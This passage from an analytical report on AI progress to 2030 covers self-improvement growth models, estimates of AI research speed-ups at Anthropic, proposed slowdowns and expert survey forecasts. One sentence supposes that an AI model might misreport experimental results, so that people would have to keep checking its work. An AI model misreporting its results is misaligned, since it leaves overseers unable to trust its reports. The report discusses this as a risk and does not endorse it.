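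The date depends heavily on the initial speed-up and on how long the gain takes to double. METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part in the study. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to the spring of 2029. If the gain takes ten months to double instead of five, the date moves to early 2030. With both changes, it moves to 2032.

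### When each improvement speeds up the next

Faster programming does not by itself make progress accelerate, because later improvements may be harder to find. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has done much of the work on when AI research could keep accelerating. He and others use an equation that economists developed to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = ν·R^λ·A^φ

A is the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. R is the amount of research, and ν is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as much research produces twice as much progress, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. If φ is below 1, each doubling of A takes more research than the last.

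Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, ν·R^λ·A^(φ−1). Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth accelerates if this exponent is positive, which means that λ must be greater than 1 − φ. Another way to write the condition is

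r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

r is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research improves AI software enough for it to do the next doubling faster.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so the second takes 10.7 months and the third 9.5. At r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, so the second takes 16 months and the third nearly 22. The table shows the difference this would make over three years.

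| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in three years if the first takes 12 months | Doublings in three years if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6.1 | No limit after 20 months |

In the bottom right cell, the equation makes software quality infinite in less than two years. Real progress would hit a physical limit first, but it could go very far before then. At r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, software quality takes about nine years to become infinite. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends more on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research than on whether r is slightly above or below 1, which matters little if progress starts slowly.

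That starting speed could be high. If AI multiplied the amount of research by ten overnight, a doubling of software quality that would have taken 12 months would take 1.2. Even at r = 0.7, where acceleration can't sustain itself because r is below 1, quality would double five times in the first year, a 32-fold improvement, before slowing down.

*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026) treats AI as one of several fields whose discoveries help the others, which makes acceleration easier. For example, if AI also designs better chips, those chips can run more automated researchers. Progress in AI research and in chips may then together sustain growth that neither could sustain alone. But new chips take years to design, manufacture and install in large numbers, so this feedback matters less for 2030 than for the decade after.

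### Estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of r and adds a new one. The earlier estimates come from Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column of the table assumes λ is 1.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
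|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several fields | None | 1–4 | 1 to 0.59 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |

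Most of the ranges include 1, so the data do not show whether research by AI would accelerate or slow down. Tadepalli calculates r by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, and the two rates are similar. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

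The efficiency figure pools four estimates that disagree widely. One is based on the price of getting a fixed score on a science test from models that anyone can download. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, this price implies that the computing power needed fell 3.2-fold a year, which on its own would make r about 1.4. For another estimate, researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular inventions. Most of the gains they could explain came from changes that help more as models get larger. Gains that did not depend on size were only about 9 percent a year, which would make r about 0.1.

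This second result is a serious problem for the self-improvement view. If past gains in efficiency depended on ever more computing power, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips might not be able to repeat them. But the number of chips is expected to grow between now and 2030, and faster progress would give companies another reason to buy more.

Tadepalli drew the model's uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Progress accelerated without limit in 49 percent of the draws. That share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen and the model leaves out some important limits.

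### More copies are not always better researchers

The simple equation treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Similarly, an efficiency gain that lets a company run twice as many copies of a model does not help with a task that no copy can do.

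Tadepalli therefore separates AI's efficiency from the share of research tasks it can do. Both have to improve fast enough for research to keep accelerating. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't do more kinds of task, the tasks people still have to do limit progress. If it can do more tasks but each copy costs as much to run as before, the company has to spread the same number of copies over more work.

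The share of research tasks that AI can do is hard to observe, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast it grows. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and that long research tasks become rarer with length in a regular pattern. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This is more than fast enough to sustain acceleration, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the draws.

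Tadepalli uses the horizon's growth rate, not its level, so the main doubt is whether AI is improving as fast on real research as on METR's tasks. Naam's data from OpenAI suggest that it is improving more slowly on real research.

### The steps that AI cannot yet do

The weak-link argument applies to research too. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, research output can rise to at most

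1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what people could produce without AI. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If σ is 0, nothing can make up for a missing step. AI that does 90 percent of the tasks can then raise research output at most tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same AI could raise it about 370-fold. Nobody has measured σ for AI research well enough to choose between such different answers.

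Deciding which experiments are worth running, which researchers call "research taste", may be hard to automate. The AI Futures Project cites early results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this on tasks with checkable answers, while METR found that models do worse where research needs judgement. Both results could be right, because a model may be good at predicting which of several experiments will work but poor at thinking of one worth doing.

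If AI developed better research taste than any human, progress could be much faster than in Tadepalli's model, which treats superhuman skill at a task only as a gain in efficiency. *AI 2027* predicts that AI's taste will improve quickly, and estimates that the very best human researchers get about four times as much from their taste as typical ones do.

Halstead raises the possibility that flaws in AI's honesty and judgement will hold research back even if limits to its technical skill do not. A company can't leave an experiment to a model that may misreport the result, so people would have to keep checking its work, which would take more of their time as AI did more of the research.

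### Experiments need scarce computing power

An automated researcher may think of a hundred improvements in a day, but a company still has to test them, and a test may require training an AI system for weeks on thousands of chips. Tadepalli considers this one of the biggest possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion but leaves it out of the model, which counts only the computing power used to run the automated researchers.

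Suppose research depends equally on researchers and on experiments, so that R is proportional to the square root of each. If AI becomes twice as efficient but the computing power for experiments stays the same, R rises by only 41 percent instead of doubling. The value of r then halves, from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress slows down instead of speeding up.

The best reply is that better software also lets a company train a model of a given quality on fewer chips, so it can run more experiments with the chips it has. AI that is good at choosing which ideas to test would also waste fewer chips on ones that don't work. These gains could reverse much of the fall in r in the example, but they help less when a method has to be tried at full size before anyone knows whether it works.

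Past data do not settle this either. Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well researchers can replace computing power range from hardly at all to quite easily. If they can hardly replace it, a company with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would learn little more than it does today.

Companies also benefit from an improvement only after a delay, because they usually have to train a new model first. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which made very fast accelerations less likely in its forecasts. Lifland still expects AI to go from automating coding to beating the top experts faster than the forecasting model predicts, because AI will also speed up the design and production of chips.

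### How much AI speeds up research today

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. It suggests that forecasts of slow progress would need revising if AI substantially automated more than half of this research. But outsiders can observe little of this, and much of the early evidence came from asking the laboratories' own staff.

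In September 2025, a group of Anthropic employees who used the company's coding tool heavily reported that it sped up their programming by a median of 1.25 times. By April 2026, the average in a survey about a newer model was four times. These figures come from different groups and use different kinds of average, which accounts for part of the increase. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support the report's conclusions. METR's earlier research also showed that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

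Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up programming would not show how much it speeds up research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to infer the effect on research from the amount of code Anthropic produces, though some colleagues disagree with the calculation. If the other steps take half of researchers' time, the same weak-link reasoning implies that faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code. A larger increase would mean that AI also sped up the other steps, or that researchers were writing more code for each idea. One reader of Kwa's post thought the second was happening and that good ideas were no easier to find than before.

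METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

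The main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, growth was only 1.4 times as fast. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

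In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, but thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

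This is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research meaningfully, but it does not show that r is above 1. AI did little of the research two years ago and does much more now, and that shift would speed up progress whether r were 0.7 or 1.2. The two cases would diverge later, when AI was doing nearly all the research and had no more work to take over.

### What the forecasters concluded

The *AI 2027* team brought its forecasts forward in November, mainly because of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. This follows from METR's figures, because 80 percent of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. This speedup comes five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, because the company's supply of chips does not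 grow with its employees' productivity.

They then extrapolated several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Reported gains in staff productivity suggest mid-2028, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated suggests late 2027. Research taste suggests July or September 2027 if it keeps improving at the recent rate. In the runs of their own model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November, the median date was February 2027. In Davidson's simple model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software alone can sustain the acceleration.

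The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from one company and METR's estimate affects several of them. If we use the 1.4-fold acceleration for all developers instead, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.3-fold.

The earlier model is another reason for caution. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Such a surprising result may mean that the forecast was wrong, that the measurement is too high, or both. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that their model was wrong. A forecaster who gave more weight to the old model would put the acceleration nearer the bottom of METR's range and move the dates less.

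Others expect a longer wait. The forecasting company FutureSearch co-wrote the timeline behind *AI 2027* but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. If its co-authors expected them in two years, in 2027, FutureSearch would have expected them in 2031. FutureSearch (2025) also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was asked in an October 2025 interview what was holding coding agents back and answered, "Actually making it work." AI has improved a great deal since then, as its effect on Anthropic's research shows, but his answer still fits the complaint that agents are unreliable on complex research code.

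Halstead's August forecast is useful because it comes from someone sympathetic to the self-improvement view. The model's probability of an automated coder was 70 percent by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 percent. That left a 40 percent chance that AI would not fully automate programming by 2030, let alone the rest of AI research. The November update has probably reduced that 40 percent chance, but the size of the reduction depends almost entirely on one partly redacted assessment.

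### Slowing down on purpose

For all its dates, the AI Futures Project assumes that companies and governments let AI research go as fast as it can. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should not, because AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its control over how the model behaves. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the delay.

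Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for improvements during the delay and use them in the training run.

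Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, which directly delays self-improvement. Lifland estimates that if the company kept the rule throughout the acceleration, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive two weeks later, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive four weeks later. The second delay is longer because the company has to wait again after every new model.

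Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements, it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months in Lifland's model, and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, from the model that badly underestimated the acceleration in November. Still, a delay of a few months would change a forecast for the end of 2027 much more than a forecast for 2030.

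Reassigning researchers could slow AI progress more than a delay would. According to a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic is also transferring a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safe. In the growth equation, if λ is 1, cutting capabilities research by a fifth slows progress by a fifth for as long as the cut lasts. But as AI does more of that research, the number of people reassigned matters less, and limiting the computing power that AI may use for research would have more effect.

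A company that slows down alone may also let a competitor get there first. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might overtake the United States. He estimates that the best Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments agreed to that delay and enforced it, the self-improvement scenario would not happen by 2030, however large r was.

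## What surveyed experts say, and what their percentages mean

Most forecasts of rapid progress come from people who work on AI, but surveys can show what a wider range of experts expects. The most detailed survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and the US economy, which uses the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In its best-known result, economists give rapid progress by 2030 a 14 percent probability, but that number is harder to interpret than it looks.

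### Who took part

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of those surveyed had ranked in the top 2 percent for a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

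The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario. They then forecast the economy, first according to their own beliefs about AI and then assuming that each scenario in turn had come true. They also gave their views on several policies. The researchers looked for contradictions in the answers and asked respondents to correct them.

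Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts, about 3 percent, finished the survey. Experts willing to spend a whole day on questions about AI may have different views from their colleagues. The Institute calls the economists "leading" in its summary, but only two of the 69 came from its group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. Of the other 67, 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on the economics of AI.

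Only 35 percent of the economists were from North America, and junior economists were over-represented, so the researchers gave extra weight to the under-represented groups. The weighting made a large difference to some results. With it, economists expect labour force participation to fall to 55 percent by 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 58 percent without it.

### The forecasts

The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the three scenarios.

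| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same answers on average, but people within each group disagreed. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a 17 percent chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more.

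Economists' median forecasts for the economy are below, with 80 percent intervals in brackets. "Overall" means that they allowed for all three scenarios.

| Measure | Latest value in the survey | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
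| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% (69.0–78.0) | 75.0% (69.8–80.4) | 75.0% (69.0–80.2) | 80.0% (69.9–85.2) |

The overall growth forecast is close to the recent average but higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

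The rapid-case figures would be large changes, but they have precedents. Annual labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of the wealth in 1939. In 2030, participation would be 2.2 percentage points lower after rapid progress than after slow progress, a difference of about 6 million people. Economists expect little of this difference to appear as unemployment, which they forecast at 5 percent overall and 6 percent in the rapid case.

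AI experts expect faster economic growth if AI progress is rapid, at 3.7 percent a year to 2030 and 5.3 percent in the late 2040s. But no group's median forecast is close to the 30 percent a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

### Why rapid progress changes the forecasts so little

Timing is part of the explanation. The growth forecast for 2030 is the average from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, whereas the scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. A system that arrived in the summer of 2030 could not affect the forecast. Most of 2025 had also passed before anyone answered. If the economy grew 2.5 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow 3.8 percent in each of the next three years to average 3.3 percent over the five. The economists' rapid case therefore implies somewhat faster growth in the later years than its average suggests.

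The economists also expect people to adopt AI slowly. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects it to assist with only 24 percent of work hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. The overall forecast, which doesn't assume rapid progress, is 10 percent. Economists pointed to the long delays with earlier technologies, and to an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and shortages of electricity and chips. Some thought rapid progress could even reduce GDP if it caused unrest or led many people to stop working. Karger and colleagues report that the fifth of respondents who forecast the fastest growth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

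The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different progress in AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of outcomes that remains once the scenario is known. The second is how far the average outcomes of the scenarios lie from one another. The researchers then divided each term into economists' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another. For growth to 2030, the shares are:

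| Source of variance | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy accounts for 16.1 percent of the variance, while disagreement about how far AI will progress accounts for only 0.3 percent. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 7 percent probability and another gives it 20 percent. Economists think rapid progress would add about one percentage point to annual growth compared with the other scenarios, so this 13-point gap changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. Economists disagree much more about growth within the rapid scenario, where the middle half of their forecasts runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

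The method makes disagreement about AI look somewhat smaller than it is. Respondents gave full intervals only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides any disagreement about which of the two is more likely. The median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are close, at 2.0 and 2.6 percent, so separating them would raise the share of variance between scenarios by only about 3 percentage points. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent, which limits the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. Finally, economists may imagine quite different AI when they read the same "rapid" description. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because most people who departed from the description did so in the same direction, imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress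 in robotics.

Cunningham may still be right about the public debate, where some people expect AI that most of these economists barely consider. But the economists themselves disagree mainly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. This disagreement grows with time, and it accounts for 40 percent of the variance in their forecasts of participation in 2050.

### The Institute's expert panel

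The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, and people in AI companies and policy every month for three years. It has separate panels of superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. Disagreement made up a much smaller share of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts. More of LEAP's questions are about AI itself, and experts may disagree about that more than about GDP.

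In the first wave, in summer 2025, the experts' average figures were 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow. Karger and colleagues later showed preliminary versions of these results to their own respondents, just below the scenario question. The preliminary average for moderate progress was 47.9 percent, and their economists then gave it 47.4 percent. The economists put about 8 points less on rapid progress and about 8 more on slow than the experts had, so they did not simply copy the earlier answers, but those answers may well have influenced them.

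In February 2026, LEAP's members answered a shortened version of the economic survey. Their median forecasts were noticeably bolder:

| Group | Slow: economic survey | Slow: LEAP | Rapid: economic survey | Rapid: LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

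The economic survey had opened in October, so most of its answers were probably older, and AI improved a great deal that winter. But the two surveys also reached different people, so the table doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Asking the same panel a question twice is a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time LEAP did this, in its eighth wave.

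LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability that economists in the other survey did, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. The median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5 percent in both surveys. If progress was rapid, LEAP's economists expected growth of 3.0 percent, compared with 3.3 percent in the other survey.

### What the 14 and 23 percent measure

Both surveys asked about the likelihood of rapid progress indirectly, by having respondents predict which scenarios a panel would choose. Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matched the world, and to give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. In its first wave, LEAP asked what percentage of its own panellists would choose each scenario.

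A forecaster with a single, consistent view should give different answers to these questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 20 percent. If progress is rapid, the forecaster sees a 90 percent chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice and expects 80 percent of panellists to pick it. If progress isn't rapid, those figures fall to 10 percent and 15 percent.

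| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | None needed | 20% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the most common choice? | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 26% |
| What percentage of panellists will choose "rapid"? | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15 | 28% |

The effect is greatest for small probabilities, because even a slight chance that the panel is wrong adds a lot to them. With the same assumptions about the panel, LEAP's 23 percent would correspond to a 12 percent chance of rapid progress, and the economists' 14 percent to a 5 percent chance.

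The best answer to LEAP's question also depends on how the Institute scores forecasts. It uses squared error, so a forecaster should give the average, 28 percent. If it used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 15 percent, because that is the more likely result.

Few people would work all this out in the middle of a long survey. Many probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress, though nobody can now tell which respondents did. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question. The Institute itself first reported the 23 percent as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording in November 2025 after critics pointed out the mistake.

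The public's answers are another reason to doubt the 23 percent. In LEAP's first three waves, members of the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons, including those on mathematics and self-driving cars. Yet they gave the "rapid" scenario 26 percent, more than the experts did.

Critics also objected that the survey offered only three scenarios, so the probability of "slow" includes every future with less progress than that scenario describes. People interpreted the description very differently. One critic thought the slow scenario already came close to human-level AI and gave it less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. A defender of the survey replied that most of it was close to what AI could do in 2025.

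The Institute gave three main replies. First, it wants to find out who forecasts well, so it needs questions whose answers can be checked. Experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count their votes. Second, it trusts a panel more than any one member. Someone who might insist in 2030 that progress was rapid, whatever happened, can still predict fairly what the others will say. Third, it pointed out that its main findings rest on several kinds of evidence, so a problem with one question does little damage to the whole.

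These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but the Institute could also have asked for people's own probabilities, as the critics suggested. The problem is more serious for a forecast of 2030 than for the Institute's other findings, because the scenario question is the one readers most want answered. The 14 percent figure suggests that economists think rapid progress is unlikely but possible, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 15 percent chance.

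### Every task or every job

Small differences in wording can matter even more. In a single survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for AI that can do every job (2116) was 69 years later than the median date for AI that can do every task (2047).

The two dates are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. The word "occupation" may make people think of a nurse or a judge, and of the objections patients and courts would raise, while "task" may suggest something more like a test. Whatever the reason, most of these researchers can't have had a settled date in mind before they answered the survey.

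Other surveys avoid dates but have similar problems. In one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Respondents may have had different definitions of AGI in mind, and "current approaches" could exclude a method that a laboratory invents next year. The result therefore doesn't show that experts expect slow progress, although it is often quoted as evidence that they do.

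Comparisons between answers to an identically worded question are more reliable than the percentages or dates themselves. If researchers give an earlier date each year, something has changed their minds, even if the date isn't reliable enough to plan around.

### The scenarios and the AI of December 2026

Four years before the end of 2030, AI has already reached much of the slow scenario and gone beyond it in places.

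| Area | Slow scenario | Moderate scenario | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Rapid improvements to things like solar cells, with human assistants | Well past slow in mathematics, less clear elsewhere |
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Near or past slow, short of moderate |
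| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Probably past slow |
| Office work | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Projects of several days, including suppliers and budgets | Near slow, well short of moderate |
| Robots and cars | Loads a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | Loads one in any American home, and taxis drive themselves anywhere | Short of moderate |

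Mathematics is the clearest case. In the slow scenario, breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people, but in 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and solved or made progress on hundreds of other problems. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025, the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave AI only a 60 percent chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

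METR's time horizon on software tasks has passed the eight hours that the slow scenario requires, but in mid-2026 agents still failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The moderate scenario is much further away because it requires AI to complete almost all five-day jobs.

The office tasks that AI mostly failed in mid-2026 were often harder than the one-hour errands in the slow scenario. The *New York Times* test used short passages, so AI's success against famous novelists is little evidence that it can keep a whole novel coherent. Robots are the main reason a panel might still choose "slow" in 2030, because the moderate scenario requires a machine that can find its way around a stranger's kitchen and load the dishwasher as fast and reliably as most people.

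For "slow" to be the best match at the end of 2030, AI would therefore have to improve very little in the next four years, or the panel would have to give a lot of weight to robots. The economists' 39 percent, from last winter, now looks too high. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far it should fall. The 39 percent is equivalent to odds of 39 to 61. If AI was N times more likely to reach its December 2026 level in a world heading for moderate or rapid progress than in one heading for slow progress, those odds should be divided by N.

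| How many times more likely | New odds of slow | New probability of slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 39 to 61 | 39% |
| 2 | 39 to 122 | 24% |
| 4 | 39 to 244 | 14% |

Doubling the estimates seems cautious given the results in mathematics, but robots and office work are reasons not to go much higher. Doubling would bring the economists' estimate close to the 25 percent that their colleagues in LEAP gave in February, before most of those results.

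This would hardly change their forecast for economic growth. Weighting their growth forecasts for the three scenarios by the original probabilities gives about 2.5 percent a year to 2030. Lowering the probability of slow progress to 24 percent and raising the other two in proportion gives 2.6 percent.

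## Whose forecasts have held up so far

Checking how earlier AI forecasts turned out can help readers decide how far to trust the surveys' percentages. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) did this in October for the previous 18 months and included his own forecasts.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted progress quite well.

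| Question | Most forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below Todd's figure | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Below Todd's figure | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
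| Annual rate of AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for the leading companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Todd had expected AI to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, but it almost reached that score more than three years early. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

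The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

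Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady, going from 2 to 4 percent on a hard test is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

### What Todd's comparison leaves open

Todd chose the questions and was one of the people graded. The company leaders did not answer the same questions as everyone else, so their ranking depends on how he interpreted their public statements.

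The questions are also closely related, because a better model raises the scores on mathematics and programming at the same time and probably brings in more revenue too. If n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

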